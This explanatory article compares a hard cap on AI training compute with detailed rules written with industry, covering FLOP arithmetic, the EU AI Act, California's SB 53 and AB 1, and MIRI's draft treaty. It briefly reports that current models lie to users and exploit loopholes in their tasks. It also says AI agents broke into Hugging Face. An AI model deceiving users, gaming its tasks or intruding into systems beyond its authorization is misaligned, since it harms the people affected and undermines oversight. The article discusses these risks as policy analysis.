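# A cap on AI training runs compared with detailed rules written with industry

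## What a limit on training runs is and what the law has now

A training-run cap is a proposed rule that would forbid anyone to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a set amount of computation. Governments have mostly written duties for AI developers instead, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting accidents, drawing on the companies' own expertise. Several of these laws use a computation threshold, usually 10^25 or 10^26 operations, to determine which developers have these duties. A developer that fulfills them may train a model as large as it likes.

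### Training, post-training, inference and FLOP

A language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training is the search for good values of those numbers. The developer starts with random values and feeds in text. At each point in the text, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one), and the training software measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Large models go through trillions of tokens this way. A training run is this whole process, counted as one project with a single total for the computation used.

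Post-training is further training of an already trained model. It turns a system that only continues text into one that follows instructions and carries out tasks. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Post-training is still training because it changes the parameters, but whether it counts toward a legal total depends on how the law defines that total.

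Inference is the use of a trained model to produce answers, during which its parameters stay fixed. It can still take a lot of compute. A model that writes pages of reasoning before it replies, or works for hours on a piece of software, uses far more than one that answers at once. A cap on training runs does not limit inference compute.

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one basic calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip or data center in FLOP per second. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set reporting thresholds of 10^26 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster.

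A rule of thumb gives the size of a run. Training takes about six FLOP for each parameter and each token: two to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and roughly four to work out the corrections. So

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than a hundred times as much as GPT-3.

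The differences between these numbers are easier to see as counts of chips. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in practice. At that rate, ten chips perform 10^22 FLOP in 29 days, which is within reach of a university group. In the same time, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes a thousand chips, 10^25 takes ten thousand, 10^26 takes a hundred thousand, and 10^27 takes a million. Newer chips are faster, so each run takes fewer of them, but ten times as much computation in the same time still takes ten times as many chips.

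### A cap and a trigger threshold

Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Under a cap at 10^26, that run is illegal regardless of the company's safety plan or test results. The company can train a smaller model or look for methods that get more out of the computation it is allowed. Under a trigger threshold at 10^26, the company can start the run immediately but takes on duties, which may include telling a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities or publishing what it found. If it meets those duties, it can train at 10^27 next.

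A mistake in the number does more harm in a cap than in a trigger threshold. A trigger threshold set too low burdens some harmless developers with paperwork, but a cap set too low stops them from building the model. A trigger threshold can therefore be approximate. It can also exempt small companies, which would make little sense in a cap because the forbidden run would simply take place at a small company.

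Some rules are stronger than a reporting duty but stop short of a cap. A law could require government approval for runs above a threshold, and the threshold would then work as a cap for any developer that fails to get approval. A law could also let an official halt a particular run after an accident, whatever the run's size. A cap, by contrast, forbids every run above the threshold without officials weighing each case.

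### The thresholds in law

| Measure | Who or what it covers | What follows | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Training runs above 10^26 FLOP | Reports to the federal government, including safety test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | General-purpose models, presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP | Notification, risk assessment and mitigation | Duties apply since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
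| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Transparency and incident reports; for large developers, a published safety framework | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of the most powerful models | Transparency, safety frameworks, incident reporting | Enacted |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | Developers of the most powerful models | Transparency, safety frameworks, incident reporting | Enacted |
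| California AB 1 | Models above 10^25 FLOP; strongest duties for developers spending over $100 million a year on frontier research and development | Risk assessment before use, state-assigned evaluators, emergency orders | Introduced 7 December 2026 |

None of the enacted thresholds is a cap. The executive order came closest to real-time oversight of training because it covered runs that companies were still planning, but it only required companies to report them. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

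Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the current text of that article of the AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which regulators are to judge with benchmarks and other technical tools. The law presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below the threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, without a new act of parliament. The Commission states in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that providers of these models must notify it when they know they are developing one, then assess and mitigate the systemic risks. Most of the relevant companies have signed a code of practice that explains how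 to do this.

In 2026 the European timetable changed for other parts of the act. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the act, took effect on 27 July. According to the law firm Cooley, it gives companies more time to meet the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that depends on what a system is for. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which takes the amendments into account, now puts the last main milestone at 2 August 2028 but still dates the duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. The 10^25 presumption is also unchanged. Arendt, another law firm, notes that models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent model providers the first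 formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

California's law has two tiers. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the statute known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, must publish basic facts about it on release and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The civil penalty, at most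 $1 million per violation, applies only to these larger developers.

So the state tells a large developer which subjects to cover, and the developer decides what to promise. The subjects include how it sets its own danger thresholds and how it uses outside evaluators. No clause forbids a training run of any size. In its findings, the legislature says it chose the number to follow the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies, and concedes that smaller companies' models may become dangerous later. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, though unlike the European Commission it can only recommend. It must consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check.

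New York and Illinois have followed. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes all three states' laws as oversight based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds an emerging consensus on the same model and cites New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 as examples.

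AB 1 would tighten California's SB 53 considerably. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary of the bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), identifies a gap in the current law. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack, because the law counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. AB 1 would cover such incidents and shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours, or one hour where lives are at imminent risk. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it, and state-assigned evaluators would work inside large developers. The bill would set the threshold for a large developer at $100 million in yearly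 spending on frontier research and development.

AB 1 would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25, according to *RTFB* (2026), a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI newsletter writer who supports the bill. That would match the European threshold and cover new models the size of the largest Llama 3.1, which SB 53 leaves out. Crossing the threshold would still trigger legal duties, not a ban. The bill's closest provision to a ban, reported in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), would let the state's Office of Emergency Services order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release. Such an order could stop a training run, but only if the office decided to issue it.

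Lawmakers introduced other bills the same day, including SB 11, which would impose an outright moratorium, according to Mowshowitz. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package with a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. A ban of that kind would forbid a type of development rather than training runs above a certain size. All of these are proposals, and White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports that the session begins in earnest only on 4 January 2027. Congress could also override them. Newsweek notes that a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would for three years block state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, though nobody has formally introduced it.

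### The positions and what divides them

Two terms from economics come up often in this debate. Regulatory capture is when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or its leading firms, rather than the public. It can happen without corruption, because a regulator that depends on companies for information and staff can come to share their view of the problem. An incumbent is a firm already established in a market, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google in the market for the most advanced AI models.

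Supporters of a hard cap want a law that forbids any training run above a set number of FLOP. Others prefer detailed rules that draw on the industry's technical knowledge, and would use compute, if at all, only as a threshold for when the rules apply. SB 53 and the European code of practice are early examples. A third group would put a binding limit on something other than the size of a training run. California's SB 27, introduced on 7 December, takes this approach. It would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers devote to research and development, and uses 10^25 FLOP only to decide which models and developers it covers (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*).

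The disagreement is partly political and partly technical. Critics of detailed rules suspect that companies that help write them will end up protected by them, and both sides cite what happened when governments tried simple limits on banks, warships and nuclear tests. On the technical side, a cap makes sense only if the computation used in training is still a guide to what a model can do, now that developers put so much into post-training and inference and keep finding ways to get more capability from less computation. A cap also requires an agreed way to count FLOP and a way for an outsider, perhaps a rival government, to check that a developer has stayed under it.

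## The case for a hard cap on training runs

Most advocates of a hard cap want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They expect that anyone who built it with present methods would lose control of it, which could kill everyone. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. That limit is about three times the compute used to train GPT-3 and a fortieth of that used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model.

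### Why the limit has to come before training

Developers train a model rather than writing its behavior by hand, and nobody can read the resulting parameters well enough to say why the model made a particular choice or what it would do in a new situation. Scher and colleagues therefore doubt that anyone could now give a superintelligence safe goals. They note that current models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite developers' efforts to prevent this.

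Some proponents of a cap argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, though they do not try to settle how likely a disaster is. They point out that governments demand strict safeguards in the nuclear industry against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The fear is therefore common among researchers, but the survey does not show that they favor a cap.

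MIRI would prefer a rule that forbids dangerous abilities rather than large computations. But its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* (2025) explains that developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, when it may be too late to contain it. Tests can also miss abilities, because testers may not find the prompts or tools that bring them out. And once a model exists that could do catastrophic damage when run, governments have to control inference as well as training, which would take more intrusive monitoring.

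Developers choose how much compute to use before training starts, whereas a company that promised to stop at a certain level of ability could overshoot without knowing it. For example, a company that plans to train 30 billion parameters on 5.5 trillion tokens can multiply those two numbers together, then by six, to get 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under MIRI's limit. Compute also costs money and requires specialized chips, so outsiders have some chance of checking the total.

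Nobody knows how much compute is dangerous. Scaling laws relate the compute used in training to a model's error when it predicts text, but researchers cannot tell from that error whether a model has an ability such as automating AI research. The laws also hold only while training methods and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

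The case for a hard cap rests on the judgment that setting the limit too high is a worse mistake than setting it too low. If it is too low, the world goes without some useful AI but can raise the limit later, whereas the damage from a limit that is too high may be permanent. Someone who accepts this will want a low limit even if they think disaster is unlikely. Someone who doubts that larger training runs could suddenly cause irreversible harm, or who expects clear warning signs first, has much less reason to want one.

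The argument also doesn't determine how high the cap should be. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, shares many of MIRI's premises, but the cap he proposes in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* starts at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than MIRI's.

### Why a number rather than a rulebook

Detailed rules can also apply before training, for instance by requiring developers to get a license first. Scher and colleagues reject that approach because a regulator can only require safety measures that exist. Nobody, including companies, regulators and standards bodies, knows how to align a superintelligence (make it reliably act in line with human values), so a company could follow every rule and still build something lethal. This objection has less force for weaker models, where existing testing and security measures can reduce harm.

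A numerical cap also leaves less room for dispute. California's SB 53 lets large developers set their own danger thresholds, but under a cap, a developer's opinion of its own model makes no difference. Scher and colleagues argue that numerical limits in arms treaties, such as the 150-kiloton cap on underground nuclear tests that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1974, prevent disputes over what qualitative terms mean. Their draft also avoids arguments about motives by presuming that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence.

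Aguirre also argues that AI may advance faster than governments can write the rules, because enforceable regulation takes time and industry is sure to oppose it. A compute limit needs the cooperation of only a handful of large companies, because the supply chain for AI chips is concentrated. He still calls compute a somewhat blunt tool, since it is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. His plan uses the cap mainly to prevent superintelligence and relies on liability and licensing to manage less capable systems.

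### From Yudkowsky's ceiling to MIRI's treaty

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which TIME published on 29 March, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Governments would cap the compute anyone may use to train an AI system, at a level he did not specify, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient.

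Yudkowsky allowed no exceptions, even for governments and militaries. He was tempted to exempt AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, but would have dropped that exemption immediately if it complicated matters. He wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. In notes added over the next two days, he explained that he was not proposing a nuclear first strike and did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

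*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed that states prohibit AI systems above a "moratorium threshold" of 10^24 FLOP and regulate those between 10^21 and 10^24. Developers in that middle range would have to show that they had appropriate safeguards, such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits, so the treaty would combine a cap with rules for systems below it. Member states would meet at least once a year to review the moratorium threshold, which Miotti and Wasil expected to fall.

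Their prohibition covered possession and use as well as development, so, as worded, it would have outlawed GPT-4, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes as the first model to pass an estimated 10^25 FLOP. MIRI's treaty, which came two years later, has the same 10^24 limit but lets people keep using existing models.

### MIRI's thresholds and how it chose them

| Size of the run | Rule in MIRI's draft |
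|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, apart from carve-outs |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP, including on older models | Forbidden |

For a run in the middle band, a developer would have to report the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from both countries must be on site and approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. Developers may use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body can ask for copies of the model during training, and can pause the run if it sees worrying abilities. Officials would therefore have far more discretion over a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP than they have under SB 53 over a run a thousand times larger.

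People could keep using older models, including the 50 to 100 that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have openly released many of these, so Scher and colleagues consider a ban on their use unworkable. They think governments could still prevent large modifications, which is why the cap on post-training is lower. The technical body could authorize bigger runs for purposes such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, though the United States or China could veto them. It could also change the thresholds. In an emergency its director-general could do so immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it.

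The 10^24 FLOP limit was below the training compute of several near-frontier models of 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. About 30 models had passed 10^25. MIRI did not think these models were dangerous in the relevant sense, and it mainly aimed to prevent superintelligence rather than freeze AI at its current level. It chose a limit below the frontier as a precaution because it did not know how far above the frontier the danger began. AI companies were already saying they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological weapons. MIRI also thought it plausible that AI would carry out frontier AI research by itself within a couple of years.

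Part of the margin allowed for delay, since MIRI imagined the treaty taking effect after one or two years. It cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP could achieve what took 9 × 10^24 in 2025, which is more than twice the compute used for DeepSeek-R1. The limit would therefore still allow new models about as good as those of 2025. MIRI added that more recent data pointed to much faster progress, which would use up the margin sooner.

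MIRI chose the lower threshold for practical reasons. Sixteen H100 chips cost around $500,000 in 2025 and would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, on the optimistic assumptions of Scher and colleagues. A hobbyist would not use that much compute by accident, and models trained with that much have so far appeared harmless. The same chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A higher cap would have been easier to police, since larger runs are harder to hide, but MIRI gave this little weight.

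MIRI calls its limit a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods available when the treaty takes effect. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits and describes many of its numbers as guesses. Miotti and Wasil had also chosen 10^24, in 2023. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, an equally strict limit would have been close to 10^23 by late 2025. The agreement on 10^24 looks more like a preference for a round number than a shared estimate of how much compute is dangerous.

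### What a cap would cost and how it could end

Scher and colleagues concede that a cap would deprive people of useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. But they argue that much of what people already value would remain. Existing models would stay in use, factories would go on making AI chips, and researchers could still build specialized systems for work such as drug discovery or climate modeling. The world would give up the next generations of general-purpose models, which may offer most of the benefits. The advocates accept that loss because they think the risk of extinction without a cap is unacceptable.

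The exemption for older models would also favor the companies that own them, and it matters more the longer governments wait to impose a cap. Each year adds more capable models to the stock that people may keep, so a later cap would sacrifice less but also protect less. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to do much through inference to advance the creation of superintelligence. AI has improved a great deal since then, and once that judgment no longer holds, a limit on training is not enough by their own account.

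Some critics would rather build defenses and adapt, as societies have done with other dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues reply that attack may take far fewer resources than defense in some fields, possibly including biological weapons. Even where defenders can eventually win, attackers may have better tools for a while. Another worry is that an authoritarian government could abuse a system that tracks chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues admit this danger but consider the present course worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

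A halt also needs a way to end. In TIME, Yudkowsky suggested that making superintelligence safe could easily take 30 years or more. Miotti and Wasil would let an international agency lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions: a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems, an established consensus on which methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to continue development. They leave the details open and say the halt might last decades. They think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

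The cap would make these conditions harder to meet, because researchers would have to show that their methods work on systems more capable than any they are allowed to train. Exemptions for safety evaluations might help. AI companies hope to speed up alignment research by having AI do it. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would work, because early systems may be unable to solve the problem and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. According to MIRI, a country that lost patience could withdraw with twelve months' notice. During that year, the treaty's governing bodies could act to ensure that the country did not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence.

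### Rival states

Advocates of a cap agree that a country that capped only its own companies would soon lose the lead to others. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the limit elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Their argument therefore supports a global cap, but gives a single country, let alone a single American state, little reason to adopt one except as a step toward a treaty.

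The draft gives other countries an incentive to join, since members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision while non-members generally could not. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out targeted cyber or military attacks on its facilities. Yudkowsky conceded in his notes to the TIME article that threatening to strike a country outside an agreement is extraordinary, because most treaties bind only those who sign them. He cited Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. MIRI relies on chip tracking and inspections to detect secret projects.

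Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. MIRI replies that political will often appears suddenly, for example after a crisis or a near miss. MIRI would start with a joint commitment not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would then notify each other of major training runs and later negotiate verifiable limits.

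A ban on superintelligence has some public support. Scher and colleagues note in the 2026 version of their paper that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and the public strongly supports it. But people who support that ban may not support limiting training runs to 10^24 FLOP.

### The limits on research

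A fixed cap gets weaker as training methods improve, because developers can build more capable models within it. Yudkowsky proposed lowering the cap, as did Miotti and Wasil. If training efficiency tripled each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 in a little over four years to stay equally strict. The clusters that inspectors have to watch would shrink at the same rate. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. They propose restricting research that makes training more efficient.

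A single discovery can weaken the cap as much as years of average progress. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. A different approach to AI might need so little compute that the cap would not affect it.

The treaty would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict methods for training across scattered sites, as well as improvements to AI chips and their manufacture. A research division would decide which of this work to monitor and which to ban. Nobody in a member country could carry out, fund, teach or publish banned research. To check compliance, officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organizations.

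Scher and colleagues think restricting research is feasible because few people do the most important work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. As a precedent, they cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but they see no other way to keep the cap effective.

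These restrictions bring back much of the argument that a single number was supposed to avoid. Officials would have to decide whether a project "would materially advance toward" superintelligence, and researchers whose work depended on the decision would have good reason to contest it. For example, a better way of selecting training data might improve both a medical model and a general-purpose one. The ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP takes up one paragraph of a treaty with fifteen articles, and most of the other articles are there to make the ban work.

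## The case for detailed rules written with industry expertise

Supporters of detailed rules think the size of a training run is a poor guide to how dangerous the resulting model is. Suppose two companies each train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. One keeps the model on its own servers, blocks requests for help with biological weapons and bans users who keep trying. The other publishes the parameters, so anyone can run the model and remove its safeguards. A cap would allow both runs or forbid both, although the second model is probably much easier to misuse. Detailed rules can treat them differently because they can cover safeguards, access and use as well as size.

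A cap can also stop a harmless model and let a dangerous one through. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024. It outperformed many frontier models at programming and mathematics, yet it would almost certainly have escaped SB 1047, the vetoed California bill that preceded SB 53 and applied to training runs above 10^26 FLOP. A cap as low as MIRI's might have stopped o1-mini, but it would also have stopped dozens of models that MIRI did not consider dangerous.

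Detailed rules can also give companies a reason to invest in safety, if what the rules allow depends on risk. A company that finds a way to make its model safer can then go further with training, and its competitors have a reason to copy the method. A cap adds no such incentive, because a run above it stays illegal however much testing or security a company adds.

### What the companies know

Governments mostly lack the knowledge to write such rules alone. The people who can test the most capable models in a scientifically valid way increasingly work in the private sector, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), whose authors include former AI chiefs of two US government agencies. Companies also know things about their own models that outsiders can't look up, such as how the models were trained and which safeguards failed in testing.

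Lawmakers without this knowledge may demand things that nobody can do. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that critics called this technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. The legislature left the requirement out of the later law. But companies have an interest in calling an expensive rule infeasible, and a regulator with no experts of its own has trouble telling whether they are right.

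AI also changes quickly. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may entrench bad policies if they act early or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. It proposes starting with rules that make companies produce evidence, then using that evidence to write better rules. Advocates of a cap face the same uncertainty and would stop training runs above the cap until it is resolved. Which response is better depends largely on whether the evidence is likely to arrive before an irreversible disaster.

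### Compute as a first filter

Many people who reject a cap still want the law to use compute thresholds. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024), like MIRI, value compute because developers can estimate it before training and outsiders such as cloud providers may be able to check it. They add that a high threshold mostly exempts small developers, because compute is expensive. Direct estimates of risk and tests of a model's abilities would measure danger better, but they are much harder to carry out and come later.

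Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute as a first filter. A developer whose run will cross the threshold notifies the regulator, then tests the model for dangerous abilities and assesses the risks. The results help determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. For example, if tests show that a model could substantially help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, the developer might have to protect the model's parameters from theft and restrict who can use it. The developer of a model of the same size that showed nothing worrying in tests might have few further duties.

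Heim and Koessler argue that compute alone should generally not settle that last step, because it is a crude proxy for what a model can do and a cruder one for the harm it might cause. They would still let a regulator require some safeguards as a precaution on the basis of compute alone, as long as it can remove them if they prove unnecessary. A cap fits that condition poorly, because developers never build the forbidden model, so nobody can test it and find that the precaution was unnecessary.

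Like advocates of a cap, Heim and Koessler see better training methods as a reason to lower the threshold over time. But regulators have reason to raise it if the models above it turn out to pose little risk, or if cheaper computing brings in many small developers. Heim and Koessler would also add measures of things compute misses, such as how many people use a model, and they think most AI rules should not depend on compute at all.

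Without a compute threshold to filter models, regulators would have to test every new model or guess which ones to test. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay in the AI policy publication Transformer, warns that testing every model would mean thousands of evaluations of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. Many startups, unlike large companies, could not pay for these evaluations. The essay proposes raising the threshold slowly as each generation of models proves safe, and restricting only models that do badly in the tests.

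*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article, likewise treats a compute threshold as a trigger for scrutiny rather than an end in itself. It adds that abilities can appear suddenly, which is another reason to look closely at the largest models. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. The article argues in response that all-or-nothing results are often what matters in practice.

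The two-stage system depends on its tests, because a dangerous model that passes them goes ahead, however large it is. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, there is no settled science of frontier assessment. Models reach the top of benchmarks, which then stop distinguishing between them, and testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are. A certificate can also go out of date when a developer changes the system. MIRI gives similar reasons for preferring a cap. Whether someone accepts Heim and Koessler's division of labor will depend on how much they trust the tests and whether they think a single missed ability could be fatal.

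### Who writes, changes and checks the rules

Detailed rules can give companies very different amounts of power. The table compares two arrangements already in use with three proposals.

| Approach | Who writes the rules | Who can change them | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The legislature lists the subjects; each large developer writes its own safety framework | The legislature can change the law; a developer can change its framework | The attorney general, relying largely on published documents, incident reports and whistleblowers |
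| EU code of practice | Independent experts, with comments from companies and others | The AI Office organizes revisions of the code; EU lawmakers can change the underlying duties | The AI Office |
| AI Futures Project's risk limit | The government sets the highest permitted risk | The government | Outside assessors |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's company-based regulation | Lawmakers decide which companies to cover and what they must do | Lawmakers, or a regulator if they give it the power | Depends on the duties lawmakers choose |
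| Hassabis's standards body | The body, at first in consultation with the companies | The body, perhaps every quarter | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories |

### California's "trust but verify"

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked for rules that followed the evidence on what AI systems could do. The expert group that took up the task recommended an approach it called "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). SB 53 put much of that approach into law three months later. It was the first US state law aimed at potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

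Each large developer is trusted to write its own safety framework. It can revise the framework later, but must publish and explain any important change. This turns a voluntary promise into a duty without requiring the state to know the best way to test a model. It also lets companies try different methods, which may be useful while nobody knows which ones work.

California's SB 53 is weaker on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. The law's protections for employees who report dangers help, but a state that waits for tips will miss problems that no employee notices or dares to report. Companies also choose the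 wording of their own commitments, and vague commitments are hard to break.

Singer and colleagues support the approach but want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also think the state must prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and its abilities could increase very quickly. "Trust but verify" would then be hard to apply, because the state could be reviewing evidence from the previous quarter while the company was already using a much more capable model.

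Changing the law is slow. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general make rules under it, but the final version dropped that power. Companies can therefore update their own frameworks much faster than the state can update its requirements.

### The European code of practice

The European Union had companies comment on a shared code instead of asking each to write its own rules. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The participants included AI companies, businesses that build on their models, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics. Four working groups discussed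 successive drafts, and participants could comment in meetings or in writing.

Model providers also met the chairs in separate workshops, starting on 23 October 2024, because the code was mainly for them. The Commission had aimed to finish by May 2025, but the final text appeared on 10 July. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that 13 independent experts produced the code. It also reports that industry groups complained the code was too restrictive, while safety advocates complained it was too deferential to technology companies.

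The code is a voluntary way to meet duties that the AI Act makes mandatory. A company that signs can show that it complies by following the code, while a company that declines has to show it some other way. The Commission's current page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. It lists 21 companies that have signed in full, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. The signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently, so companies still have a say in what it means in practice.

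This arrangement separates the technical detail from the legal duty. The experts can describe current methods of managing risk in a document that is easier to revise than a statute, and a company can use a better method if it convinces the AI Office. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had to judge the code adequate before companies could rely on it in this way. That process did not depend on companies accepting every line.

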